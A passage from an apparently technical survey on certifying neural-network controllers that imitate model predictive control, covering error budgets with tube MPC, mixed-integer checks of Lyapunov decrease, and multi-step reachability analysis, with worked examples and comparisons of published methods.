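If the plant has m inputs, γ is the largest difference in any one of them. Solving 2m MILPs gives the largest positive and largest negative difference in each input. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the MILP in step 4 with an error bound computed from the training data and Lipschitz constants.

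If the test fails, the solver also returns the state with the largest error. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, suggest adding this state to the training data, using more samples, and widening the layers. Raising the budget is another option, but it changes the tube MPC law, so the network needs new training data.

### What the error budget costs

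Tube MPC plans for an imaginary copy of the plant that has no disturbance, with state z and input v. It then applies u = v(0) + K(x − z(0)), where the second term pulls the real state towards the planned one. Subtracting the equations of the two plants gives the deviation at the next step:

x⁺ − z⁺ = (A + BK)(x − z) + Bw.

Let E be a set that this deviation never leaves as long as the disturbance stays within the budget. The real state then stays in a tube around the plan with cross-section E. To leave room for the deviation, the plan must keep z away from the state limits by the size of E, and v away from the input limits by the size of the correction K(x − z). The solver may choose any z(0) for which x − z(0) lies in E. Since software can compute E and the tighter limits in advance, the problem is still a quadratic program with linear constraints, and its KKT conditions encode it as before.

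For the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with K = −1, the deviation halves at each step before the disturbance adds at most e, so E is the interval from −2e to 2e. The correction can use up to 2e of the input, which leaves |v| ≤ 1 − 2e for the plan. With this limit, the plan can keep z from growing only if |z| ≤ 2(1 − 2e). The real state can be 2e farther out, so the certifiable range is

|x| ≤ 2(1 − 2e) + 2e = 2(1 − e).

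This agrees with the direct calculation in the first section, which gave 1.9 for an error of 0.05. With a horizon of N = 10, the limit is slightly lower, since the tube MPC problem has a solution only up to 1.88. No other design could certify states beyond 1.9 from the error bound alone, because from any such state an error of 0.05 drives the plant out of bounds even under the full input of −1. At x = 1.9, the same input and error leave the state unchanged.

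| Error budget | Largest certifiable distance from the origin | Distance within which the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At a budget of 0.5, the state may end up as far away as it started, and the certificate is worthless.

In this example the tube MPC applies the same inputs as the original MPC, though for most plants the two control laws differ. For x > 2e, the tube MPC places z(0) at x − 2e, the permitted point closest to the origin. The correction contributes −2e and the planned input contributes the rest, so the total input is −x, or −1 once the planned input reaches its own limit.

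The bound also doesn't account for the direction of the error, which can make it very conservative. The two-neuron network from the previous section clips −1.5x to the interval from −1 to 1, while the MPC law clips −x. They differ most at |x| = 2/3, by 1/3, and wherever they differ, the network applies extra control effort in the right direction. With an allowed error of 1/3, the certificate covers initial states up to 4/3 in magnitude and guarantees only that the state ends up within 2/3 of the origin. The network actually brings every state within 2/3 of the origin to exactly 0 in one step, and every initial state below 2 in magnitude reaches that interval.

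### The switch near the target

The error bound alone cannot prove convergence to the target, because inside E a network within its budget may hold the state away from it. Schwan and colleagues therefore replace the network by the linear law u = Kx whenever x lies in E. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The matrix A + BK is stable.
- E is invariant under x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Bw for every disturbance within the budget.
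- The tube MPC steers the state towards E under every such disturbance.

By the theorem, the combined controller is asymptotically stable on a polyhedron X if γ ≤ e on X. Inside E there is no approximation error, so the linear law keeps the state in E and drives it to the target.

The state must not be able to leave X, because the bound on the network's error does not apply outside it. The set of states where the tube MPC problem has a solution is a safe choice for X, because the tube MPC keeps the state in that set under any disturbance within the budget.

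The proof also has a gap, because it shows that the state approaches E but only assumes that the state reaches it. This assumption can fail if γ equals e. It fails for the first section's network with a constant offset of 0.05 when the budget is also 0.05. From x = 0.5, the state moves to 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125. Its distance from 0.1, the edge of E, halves at every step but never reaches zero, so the controller never switches.

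The strict inequality γ < e ensures that the state enters E in designs like that of Schwan and colleagues, where K is the gain of the linear-quadratic regulator and the terminal cost matches it. Near the target, the tube MPC law is then Kx, and under the network's error the state approaches a copy of E scaled by the factor γ/e. If E has an interior, this copy lies strictly inside it, so the state enters E after finitely many steps. With an offset of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the state of the small plant goes from 0.5 to 0.29, 0.185, 0.1325, 0.106 and 0.093. The fifth step takes it into E, and from then on the linear law halves it at each step.

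The certificate covers the controller with the switch, so the software on the device must include both the test for x in E and the linear law. The input can jump by up to γ when the controller switches.

### A DC-DC power converter

Schwan and colleagues applied both an ordinary and a tube MPC to a converter that turns one DC voltage into another. The state is a current, which must stay between 0 and 0.2 amperes, and an output voltage, which must stay between 0 and 7 volts. The input is the duty cycle, the fraction of each switching period for which the switch is on. The target is 0.05 amperes and 5 volts, which requires a duty cycle of 0.338.

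They first approximated an ordinary MPC with a horizon of 10. The middle layer of their controller solves a quadratic program with three variables and learned parameters, so the controller is not a standard ReLU network. After training on 5,000 states, its worst-case error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the input's full range. The largest error occurred at zero current and 6.79 volts, near a corner of the permitted region. This baseline MPC had no error budget to compare with 0.24, so Schwan and colleagues certified the controller by checking the optimal cost directly.

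For the tube MPC, they set the budget at 0.1 and doubled the horizon to 20, which enlarged the region where the problem has a solution. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, again on 5,000 states. The MILP gave a worst-case error of 0.073, within the budget. The certificate covers every state where the tube MPC problem has a solution.

| | Ordinary MPC | Tube MPC |
|---|---|---|
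| Horizon | 10 | 20 |
| Approximating controller | small quadratic program with trained parameters | ReLU network, 2 × 50 neurons |
| Error budget | none | 0.1 |
| Worst-case error | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| Certified through | decrease of the optimal cost | error within the budget |
| Ran on the microcontroller | yes | no |

The hardware test used the approximation of the ordinary MPC, so it provides no evidence about the tube network. On an inexpensive microcontroller with an 80 MHz clock, each evaluation took between 22.0 and 27.5 microseconds, well within the sampling period of 100 microseconds. During start-up, the current and voltage stayed within their limits and settled in 2.33 milliseconds.

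In a real converter, the input disturbance bound of 0.1 must cover both the approximation error and physical disturbances. Schwan and colleagues note that an input disturbance normally represents the distortion from switching, but they use it to represent the network's approximation error. Since the two effects add up, a worst-case approximation error of 0.073 leaves only 0.1 − 0.073 = 0.027 for real input disturbances.

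The published design has a small inconsistency at the input limits. The network's last layer clips its output to the range from −1 to 1, although the duty cycle cannot be negative. With an error of 0.073, the network could therefore output a duty cycle of −0.073. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would prevent this. The MILP would not need to be solved again, because the MPC input already lies in this range and clipping therefore cannot increase the network's error.

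Fabiani and Goulart extend this argument to any polyhedral set of permitted inputs, but the argument can fail for such sets when γ is the largest difference in any one component of the input. Suppose the MPC input is (0, 0), the network returns (1, 1), and the limit is u₂ ≤ u₁/2. The nearest permitted input is (1.2, 0.6), so the projection increases the error from 1 to 1.2. For limits other than simple intervals, the MILP should include the projection.

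### Certifying without a tube

Fabiani and Goulart leave the original MPC unchanged and derive its tolerance from its optimal cost V. Without errors, V falls by at least a fixed factor q < 1 at every step. An error of size γ moves the next state by at most sγ, where s depends on B and on the norm. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, then

V(x⁺) ≤ qV(x) + Lsγ.

Let c be the highest level for which the set of states with V ≤ c fits within the state limits. The first condition is

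γ < (ρ − q)c / (Ls)

for some ρ between q and 1. Under this condition, the state never leaves that set. V falls by at least the factor ρ at each step until it reaches the lower level Lsγ/(ρ − q), and it stays below that level afterwards. The geometric decrease means that this takes finitely many steps. A larger ρ allows a larger error but guarantees slower convergence.

For the small plant with a horizon of 2 and initial states up to |x| = 1.5, the optimal cost at the boundary is 10.875, with a slope of 22.5, and the cost falls by 4.25 in one step. As ρ approaches 1, the condition allows errors up to 4.25/22.5 = 0.189. The true limit for this range is 0.25, since 2(1 − 0.25) = 1.5. The condition's limit is about a quarter lower because it applies the steepest slope of V everywhere.

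The second condition concerns the region near the origin, where the MPC law is linear. If the network's error vanishes at the origin and grows slowly enough with distance, the state converges all the way and no switch is necessary. Let ς and λ < 1 be constants such that ‖(A + BK)ᵏ‖ ≤ ςλᵏ for every k. The Lipschitz constant of the error must then be below

−λ ln λ / (s′ς),

where s′ is another constant that depends on B and the norm. For the small plant, λ = 0.5 and the other constants are 1, so the limit is 0.347. A direct calculation allows anything below 0.5, because |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + Lipschitz constant)·|x|. The two-neuron network fails either way: its slope near the origin differs from that of the MPC law by exactly 0.5, although it reaches the origin in one step.

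Most trained networks have a nonzero output at the origin, so the second condition does not apply to them. One remedy is to subtract this value from the network's output everywhere, which leaves the Lipschitz constant of the error unchanged and at most doubles the worst-case error.

An MILP can also compute the Lipschitz constant of the approximation error. Both controllers are piecewise affine, so this constant is the largest difference between their slopes. To find the slope of the MPC law at x, the program shifts x by one unit along each axis and holds fixed the 0-1 variables that encode which limits are active at x. It allows negative slacks and multipliers at the shifted points, because different limits may be active there. In the small plant at x = 0.5, no limit is active and u = −0.5. Shifting the state to 1.5 gives u = −1.5, which violates the input limit but yields the correct slope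 of −1. The network's slope is the product of its weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of neurons that are off. The neurons' 0-1 variables determine which rows are zero.

Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on systems of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three inputs. They trained each network on 20,000 states and solved the MILPs on a laptop.

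| Case | Neurons | Worst-case error | Limit | Lipschitz constant of the error | Limit | Time for both MILPs | Proven convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 s | to the origin |
| b | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 225 s | to the origin |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1,457 s | to a neighbourhood |
| d | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 868 s | to the origin |
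| e | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,119 s | to the origin |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3,497 s | to a neighbourhood |

Computing the explicit MPC law took 122 seconds for case a and 810 seconds for case b. In the other four cases, it did not finish within an hour. In simulations from 1,000 random starts per case, the networks' average cost was within about 0.01% of the MPC's, even in cases c and f. Failing the second condition is therefore weak evidence of how well a network controls the plant.

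The margins on the worst-case error look large partly because this plant is easy to stabilize. In cases a and b, the limit on the error exceeds 1, the largest permitted input, so even a network that always returned 0 would pass the first condition. This is plausible, since masses on damped springs come to rest without control. The limits also use ρ = 0.9999, which guarantees only that V falls by at least 0.01% per step outside the final set.

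A more serious weakness is that Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and the Lipschitz constant of V numerically. The MILPs compute the network's error exactly, but the result is a proof only if these constants are also valid bounds. The conditions can also be too strict for an unstable plant. Schwan and colleagues found this with a double integrator, where they could not prove convergence to the origin for any of the networks they tested.

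### Maxout networks

The MILP for the worst-case error also works for other piecewise affine networks. Teichrib and Schulze Darup describe it for maxout networks in a poster based on three conference papers from 2021 to 2023. Each maxout neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions of its inputs. A ReLU neuron is the special case with two functions, one of which is zero.

Maxout suits MPC because a single neuron can represent each of the two convex functions whose difference gives an input of the MPC law. For the small plant,

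u = max(1, x) − max(0, x + 1).

A maxout neuron needs one 0-1 variable per affine function, and these variables must add up to 1. The neuron's output z must be at least as large as every function and no larger than the selected one. For z = max(1, x) with |x| ≤ 2, the constraints are:

z ≥ 1, z ≥ x
z ≤ 1 + (1 − s₁)
z ≤ x + 3(1 − s₂)
s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₁, s₂ ∈ {0, 1}

If s₁ = 1, the first two lines force z = 1 and require x ≤ 1. If s₂ = 1, they force z = x and require x ≥ 1. The poster gives no run times, so it is unclear whether maxout networks are easier to certify than ReLU networks of similar accuracy.

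### How large a network is sure to work

With any of these procedures, an engineer has to guess the network's size and test the network after training. Li and You derived a size at which some ReLU network is guaranteed to pass the test. Like Fabiani and Goulart, they keep the original MPC, but they change the training targets so that the network respects the input limits without clipping. They shrink the set of permitted inputs by a margin ε and move every MPC input to the nearest point of the smaller set. A network within ε of these targets cannot exceed the original limits. For the small plant with ε = 0.02, the targets lie between −0.98 and 0.98, and such a network deviates from the MPC by at most 0.04.

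To state the bound for a plant with n states and m inputs, let δ be the permitted deviation from the MPC, L the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law, and R the largest distance from the origin in the certified region. Let r be the ratio between the largest distance from the origin to a permitted input and the radius of the largest ball of permitted inputs around it. For whole numbers W and D that satisfy

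W²D² log₃(W + 2) ≥ (524 √(nm) rRL/δ)ⁿ,

a suitable network exists with width m·3ⁿ⁺³·max(n⌊W^(1/n)⌋, W + 2) and depth 11D + 19 + 2n. The proof of stability also requires δ to be below a limit that depends on the optimal cost.

The number of regions of the explicit MPC law does not appear in the bound, but the number of states appears as an exponent. At a fixed width, halving δ multiplies D by 2^(n/2), a factor of 2 for a plant with two states and 64 for one with twelve. The constants are also large. For an error of 0.05 on the small plant over |x| ≤ 1.9, D = 1 gives a width of 5,994 and a depth of 32, although two neurons reproduce the law exactly.

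For their double integrator, Li and You obtained a largest permitted deviation of 0.0078. One of the networks guaranteed by the theorem has a width of about 666,000, a depth of 2,223 and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters. They then trained a 177-parameter network with three hidden layers of eight neurons each, and certified it by MILP.

Training minimized a smooth version of the largest error instead of the mean squared error. Because the explicit MPC law was available, the network could be compared with the known affine law in each region, without using the KKT conditions. With a margin of ε = 0.000891, the solver found that the network deviates from its targets by at most 0.0000143 and that its output never exceeds 0.9991 in magnitude. Including the margin, the total deviation from the MPC is at most 0.000905, well below the limit of 0.0078.

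The certified region covers 74% of the area where the MPC problem has a solution. Every trajectory that starts in the region converges to a set with 1.0% of the region's area. Fabiani and Goulart's bound on V would give a larger final set, with a cost level of 4.37 instead of 0.63, because it uses the steepest slope of the optimal cost in the whole region, while Li and You use the fact that the cost flattens near the origin. In 60 simulations from near the boundary, every trajectory entered the smaller set within 9 steps and then continued to the origin, which the certificate does not guarantee. About 98% of the total deviation comes from the margin ε, so a smaller margin could give a much smaller final set if a network trained on the new targets is as accurate.

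Li and You also let the permitted error grow with distance from the origin. They stretch the network's input space near the origin and scale down its output there. With this scaling, the network size the theorem requires grows as a power of log(1/δ) instead of a power of 1/δ as the target set shrinks. On the plant with twelve states, the state settled within 0.00001 of the origin under two networks scaled this way, compared with almost 0.001 under the unscaled ones.

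However, these networks have no certificate, because the theorem requires the error bound to hold at every state and they met it at 99.9% and 99.4% of the test states. The scaling involves the Euclidean norm and a logarithm, which also rules out an exact mixed-integer encoding.

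## Certifying stability by checking a Lyapunov function directly

A single error budget sets the same limit at every state, although a plant tolerates much larger errors at some states than at others. In the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, a state x > 0 moves closer to the origin exactly when the input lies between −2.5x and −0.5x. This range is narrow near the origin, where even a small input can overshoot. Near x = 2, the only available inputs in the range are close to the input limit of −1.

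| x | Inputs that bring the state closer | Allowance around the MPC law | Allowance around the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 to −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 | −1 to −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 to −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | −1 to −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |

The two-neuron network clips −1.5x. With an extra input error of size e, |x| still decreases if e is below |x| for |x| ≤ 2/3, or below 1 − |x|/2 for larger |x|. This bound on the error is zero at the origin, largest at |x| = 2/3, and zero again at the edge, |x| = 2. The MPC law clips −x, and its bound is |x|/2 up to |x| = 1 and the same as the network's beyond that.

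A uniform error bound can be no larger than the smallest error allowed anywhere in the certified region, so it excludes states at both ends. This is why the error-based certificate for the two-neuron network stopped at |x| = 4/3. But the control input from the network lies within the required range at every state with 0 < |x| < 2, which proves convergence to the origin from all of them.

In larger plants, the state of a stable loop can move away from the origin for a few steps before it settles, so the direct method checks a Lyapunov function instead of the distance to the origin. The optimal cost J* of the baseline MPC is a natural candidate because it is known to decrease under the MPC law. The method searches for a state where J* fails to decrease when the network controls the plant.

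### Two conditions on the optimal cost

Schwan and colleagues work with a direct condition and a stricter one that implies it. The direct condition is

J*(Ax + Bû(x)) < J*(x)

for every state x in the set except the origin. For the small plant, J* grows with |x|, so the condition holds exactly when |x| falls.

The stricter condition follows from the shifted plan of the first section. Let J(x, û) be the cost of the best plan that starts with the network's input û and is free to choose the other inputs. After one step, the engineer can drop û from this plan and append the terminal law, as in the proof for the MPC. The cost at the next state is then at most J(x, û) − ℓ(x, û). It is below J*(x) if

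J(x, û) − J*(x) < ℓ(x, û).

The left side is the increase in cost from using the network's input instead of the optimal one, and it must be smaller than the step's stage cost.

For the small plant with N = 2 and x = 1.5, suppose the network applies −0.95 instead of −1. The best plan that starts with −0.95 has a cost of 11.355, which is 0.48 above the optimum of 10.875. This excess is well below the stage cost of 4.055, so the stricter condition holds. It fails if the network applies −0.8, because the next state is then 1.45 and no permitted input can bring it into the terminal set |x| ≤ 1 in the one remaining step. The direct condition still holds, because a new plan of length 2 from 1.45 has a cost of 9.81, which is less than 10.875. At x = 1.5, the stricter condition accepts inputs up to −0.917, and the direct condition accepts all inputs below −0.75. With a horizon of 10, the two conditions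 agree at this state.

Only the stricter condition relies on the terminal cost V, and the paper's printed assumption about V has a sign error. It allows V to increase by up to ℓ(x, Kx) under the terminal law, but the proof requires V to decrease by at least ℓ(x, Kx). The equality for the linear-quadratic regulator just below the assumption has the right sign, as does the corresponding condition in *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024).

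The difference matters to anyone who implements the assumption as printed. For the small plant with V = 0.5x², the terminal law u = −0.5x and the terminal set |x| ≤ 2, the state never moves under the terminal law, so V does not change and the printed assumption holds. The MPC with a horizon of 1 then minimizes x² + 2u² + 0.5(1.5x + u)², which gives u = −0.3x. This baseline is unstable, because x⁺ = 1.2x until the state approaches its limit.

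### The mixed-integer quadratic program

To check the direct condition, a solver maximizes J*(x⁺) − J*(x) over all states x in the set. This is a two-level problem, because each value of J* is itself the result of a minimization. Only one of the two needs special treatment. Since J*(x) enters with a minus sign, the outer maximization already pushes the cost of the plan at x as low as possible. The plan at x⁺ is different: without further constraints, the solver would pick an expensive plan there and report an increase that never happens. The KKT conditions force this plan to be optimal. With J(x, v) as the cost of a plan v, the program is:

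maximize J(x⁺, v⁺) − J(x, v)
subject to
- x lies in the set, and v satisfies the MPC limits at x
- û is the network's output at x (big-M constraints)
- x⁺ = Ax + Bû
- v⁺ satisfies the KKT conditions at x⁺ (with one 0-1 variable per limit)

The stricter condition gives a program of the same form, in which the KKT conditions apply to the best plan that starts with û.

The objective must include the full cost, even the term that depends only on x, which the KKT encoding could ignore. For the small plant with a horizon of 1, the encoding used ½u² + xu, and the full cost is 12 times this plus 10x². Without the 10x² term, the optimal value near the origin would be −6x² instead of 4x². It would decrease as the state moved away from the origin, so the solver would certify an unstable loop.

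All constraints are linear, but the objective is the difference of two convex quadratic functions. It curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the problem is an indefinite MIQP. Fixing the 0-1 variables no longer leaves an easy problem, so a solver that guarantees the global optimum must also split the ranges of continuous variables and, on each piece, replace the nonconvex squared terms with linear bounds.

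Under the MPC law itself, for example, x⁺ = 0.5x near the origin, and the cost changes by 4(x⁺)² − 4x² = −3x². On the piece 0 ≤ x⁺ ≤ h, replacing (x⁺)² with its upper bound, the chord h·x⁺, raises the bound on this change to h²/4. Halving the piece divides the bound by four, but repeated halving never brings it to zero. The solver therefore eventually stops at its tolerance without proving a strict decrease close to the origin.

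The same difficulty arises for trained Lyapunov functions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that quadratic terms in such a function lead to a generally nonconvex MIQP. It excludes a small neighbourhood of the origin from the check and notes that the result therefore does not establish asymptotic stability. A separate calculation can cover this neighbourhood if no neuron switches and no MPC limit becomes active there. The network is then linear, û = K̂x, and J* is a quadratic function xᵀPx, which decreases if the matrix (A + BK̂)ᵀP(A + BK̂) − P has only negative eigenvalues. For the two-neuron network, this matrix is the single number 0 − 4 = −4.

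A network that does not return exactly zero at the origin fails the test for a better reason, because the cost does not fall near the origin. With a constant offset of 0.05 from the MPC law, the cost of the small plant does not fall anywhere from x = −0.033 to x = 0.1. The solver would return x = 0.033, where the cost rises by 0.013. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) removes such an offset after training by finding the smallest change to the last layer's weights and bias that makes the output at the origin zero. This also changes the network's output elsewhere, so the network has to be certified after the change.

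If the MPC problem has no solution at x⁺, no v⁺ satisfies the KKT conditions, so the program excludes the state x. For the small plant with N = 2, an input of −0.6 at x = 1.5 leads to x⁺ = 1.65, where no plan exists. The solver would not report x = 1.5, although it is the worst state. A separate check has to rule out such cases first. The states where the MPC problem has a solution form a polyhedron, so one MILP per face can find how far x⁺ can lie beyond that face.

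### From a decrease to a stable region

Proving that a function decreases in one step from every state in a set does not by itself prove stability. Detailleur and colleagues give an extreme example with the plant x⁺ = 2x on the interval |x| ≤ 0.5. The function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it decreases at every step from a nonzero state in the interval. But the state doubles each time. V has a peak at the origin instead of a minimum, so it decreases as the state moves away from the origin.

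The optimal cost of an MPC rules out this example, because it is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. However, a decrease in this cost does not keep the state inside the checked set. Suppose the engineer checks the small plant only for −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1.5, and the network applies −0.95 at x = 0.4. The next state is −0.35. The cost has fallen from 0.64 to 0.49, as required, but the state is now outside the checked set, and the solver has proved nothing about what happens next. Similarly, in a plant with position and velocity, if a mass brakes too late near a position limit, its cost can fall as it slows down even though it crosses the limit.

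The remedy, as in the first section, is to use a sublevel set J* ≤ c that lies inside the checked set. A trajectory cannot leave this sublevel set, because the cost would have to rise. Korda and Jones (2015), in *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers*, therefore claim asymptotic stability only on the largest sublevel set inside the set they check.

The largest suitable c is the smallest value of J* on the boundary of the checked set. For a polyhedron, finding it takes one convex quadratic program per face, which minimizes jointly over the state on that face and the plan. In the example above, the boundary points are −0.2, where J* is 0.16, and 1.5, where J* is 10.875. So c is 0.16 and the certificate covers only |x| ≤ 0.2, which makes a symmetric set the better choice.

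This gives an inner approximation of the stable region, the set of all initial states from which the plant respects its limits and converges. If the Lyapunov function fails to decrease somewhere in the set being tested, the engineer can shrink the set and repeat the test. An outer approximation shows how much larger the inner one could be. Schwan and colleagues show that an MILP can compute both kinds of approximation.

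Every initial state in the stable region must satisfy the constraints for the next k steps, so the set of all states that do is a simple outer approximation of the region. For a chosen direction d, an MILP can maximize dᵀx over this set. The maximum bounds the stable region in that direction, and the bounds for several directions together define a polyhedron that contains the region.

The defective network from the first section, which returns ±0.95 where |x| exceeds 1.9, shows how close the two approximations can get. Its stable region is |x| ≤ 1.9. With a baseline horizon of 10, the optimal cost falls at every nonzero state up to 1.9 and rises beyond that, so the inner approximation can reach the exact limit. The outer approximation extends to 1.967 for k = 1, 1.913 for k = 5 and 1.902 for k = 10. The gap is usually wider for networks with more states, because the stable region need not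 have the shape of a sublevel set of J*.

### The double-integrator comparison

Schwan and colleagues compared the direct method with Fabiani and Goulart's conditions on a double integrator. Those conditions required a worst-case error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant of the error below 0.0436. None of the networks they tested met these limits, but the direct method certified even small networks.

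The error limit is strict because it applies the steepest slope of J* everywhere, as the previous section showed. The Lipschitz limit is sensitive to small irregularities. Suppose a network for the small plant returns −0.49 from x = 0.49 to x = 0.5 and matches the MPC law again by x = 0.51. Its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is wrong by 1 there, nearly three times the limit of 0.347. The cost still falls at all these states because x⁺ is at most 0.5x + 0.01.

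Some networks failed the direct test as well. The solver then returns a state where the cost does not fall, and the obvious next step is to simulate the loop from that state. The trajectory may never settle, or it may still converge. Suppose a network for the small plant applies −0.8 at x = 0.2, which sends the state to −0.5, and then applies 0.75, which sends it to the origin. The first input is a poor choice, and the cost rises from 0.16 to 1 before it drops to zero, but the trajectory converges. A failed test shows only that J* is not a Lyapunov function for the loop, not that the loop is unstable.

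### Testing the MPC itself

It is easiest to measure how often a stabilizing controller fails such a test when the controller is linear, because the closed-loop eigenvalues then show whether the loop is stable. Simon and Löfberg (2016), in *Stability analysis of Model Predictive Controllers using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, did this for an MPC without constraints or a terminal cost on an unstable plant with two states. Among horizons from 1 to 50, the loop is stable from N = 8 onwards. The test with the optimal cost as the Lyapunov function proves stability only from N = 21, so it fails for 13 horizons at which the loop is stable.

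Simon and Löfberg developed their test for MPC laws that lack the usual stability proof, years before Schwan and colleagues applied the idea to networks. Simon and Löfberg also searched for a state where the optimal cost rises, and they encoded the plans at both steps by their KKT conditions. This gave the same kind of indefinite MIQP, which they turned into an MILP.

The trick is to use the KKT conditions a second time. Collect all continuous variables in a vector y, so that the objective is ½yᵀWy and the inequalities are Cy ≤ b + Dz, where z contains the 0-1 variables. The equations have zero on their right-hand sides. For fixed z, every minimum satisfies the KKT conditions with some multipliers η ≥ 0 for the inequalities. Multiplying the stationarity condition by yᵀ and using complementarity gives

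½yᵀWy = −½(b + Dz)ᵀη.

The right side contains only products of a multiplier and a 0-1 variable, which big-M constraints can replace exactly. Because W is indefinite, the conditions also admit points that are not minima. These points don't change the minimum, because each is feasible and its true objective value cannot be below the minimum.

The drawback is a larger program. Each MPC limit adds four inequalities to Cy ≤ b + Dz, and each inequality needs its own 0-1 variable. For a single input with an upper and a lower limit and a horizon of 10, the two plans have 40 limits, so the MILP has 200 such variables. Simon and Löfberg added redundant constraints that exclude impossible combinations, such as an input being at both its limits at once. On a stable plant with two states, they compared the solver's time with that of an older test based on linear matrix inequalities. Both tests proved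 stability for every horizon.

| Horizon | Matrix inequalities | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5.36 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 22.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 80.06 | 0.61 |

They then applied the test to the pitch motion of a fighter aircraft, which is unstable without control. The MPC passed for horizons from 2 to 10, even without its terminal constraint. It also passed with move blocking, a common way to reduce the number of unknowns by holding each planned input for several steps. The standard proof does not work with move blocking, because shifting the plan by one step breaks the pattern of held inputs. They simulated each design from 1,000 random starts, and every trajectory converged if the MPC problem had a solution at its starting point.

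Simon and Löfberg assume recursive feasibility throughout and say that the engineer must test it first. *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws* (Holaza, Takács and colleagues, 2015) uses the same KKT encoding in an MILP to check whether trajectories under an MPC enter a set of unsafe states.

The baseline does not need a terminal set for network certification, because the direct condition only requires J* to decrease under the network, for whatever reason. Shortening the baseline's horizon and dropping its terminal constraint leaves fewer constraints to encode. Simon and Löfberg also point out that any other positive definite quadratic function can replace the optimal cost in their test.

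### Searching for a better function

Korda and Jones use the solver to find the Lyapunov function. They start from the same KKT conditions but keep complementarity as the polynomial equation λᵢ · slackᵢ = 0, so they need no 0-1 variables. They then look for a polynomial V that falls by at least ‖x‖² at every step allowed by these equations and inequalities. An expression is nonnegative whenever the conditions hold if it can be written as a sum of squares plus terms that are nonnegative under those conditions. Finding such a representation is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

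V may depend on the planned inputs and the multipliers as well as the state. This makes the search much richer, because the optimal cost of an MPC is a polynomial in these variables but only piecewise quadratic in the state. The method also applies to polynomial plants and to solvers that stop after a fixed number of iterations, neither of which the MIQP covers in general.

Korda and Jones's largest example is a linearized quadcopter with seven states and four inputs. Its controller takes a single gradient step towards the solution of a one-step MPC problem and clips the result. They found a quadratic V that decreases throughout the region where every state lies between −1 and 1, and certified the sublevel set V ≤ 6.37 inside it. Solving the semidefinite program took 0.55 seconds, and preparing it took about 19. They describe the approach as tractable only for problems of moderate size, unless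 the engineer exploits special structure.

A ReLU neuron fits the same framework, since z = max(0, a) is equivalent to z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0. Detailleur and colleagues used this to certify a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 samples of a tube MPC for an unstable plant with two states. They searched for V and an invariant set together and enlarged the set in seven rounds. The final set is smaller than the region where the tube MPC problem has a solution, but part of it lies outside that region. A test based on the optimal cost cannot certify the states in that part, because J* is not defined there.

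## Certifying constraint satisfaction over several time steps

An engineer can also leave the baseline MPC out of the program and check directly whether the network keeps the plant within its limits. For each of the next K steps, the program is used to enclose the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step after starting in a given set S. If every enclosure lies within the state limits, no trajectory from S violates them during those K steps.

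### The K-step problem

Sosnin and Tsay enclose the reachable set in a polytope and choose the directions of its faces in advance. For each direction c, they solve one MILP:

maximize cᵀx(K)
subject to
- x(0) ∈ S
- x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) for k = 0, …, K−1
- u(k) is the network's output at x(k) (big-M constraints)

The maximum d of cᵀx over the reachable states gives the position of the face with normal c, because every reachable state satisfies cᵀx ≤ d. The reachable set can be nonconvex, so the polytope formed by these faces may contain states that the closed loop never visits. Testing whether the reachable set lies inside a given polytope is still exact, because the test uses the normals of that polytope's own faces as the directions c.

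Each step needs its own copy of the network's constraints, because a neuron can be active at one step and inactive at the next. Since the plant is linear, its update acts as one more affine layer. The K steps therefore form a single deep network, in which skip connections carry each state x(k) past the controller's layers to the sum Ax(k) + Bu(k). Four steps with Sosnin and Tsay's six-layer controller give 24 hidden layers and 4 × 60 = 240 binary variables. The weights are the same in every copy, but each copy's big-M constants must hold for all states possible at its step. Simple methods for computing these constants give looser values with every further step.

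The exact MPC law of the small plant needs only two neurons, so three steps need six binary variables. The enclosing polytope is an interval, so computing it takes two MILPs, one for each end. From |x| ≤ 1.9, the largest state after one step is 1.5 · 1.9 − 1 = 1.85. It is 1.775 after two steps and 1.6625 after three. By symmetry, the smallest states are the negatives of these.

*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) applies this formulation to networks that imitate MPC. It uses one constant M for all neurons and requires only that M exceed the largest output of any neuron. This requirement is too weak because M must also be at least the magnitude of the most negative pre-activation. For example, if a network's only neurons are max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), neither outputs more than 0.9 on |x| ≤ 1.9, so M = 1 meets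 the requirement. But with M = 1 the constraints exclude every state except x = 0.

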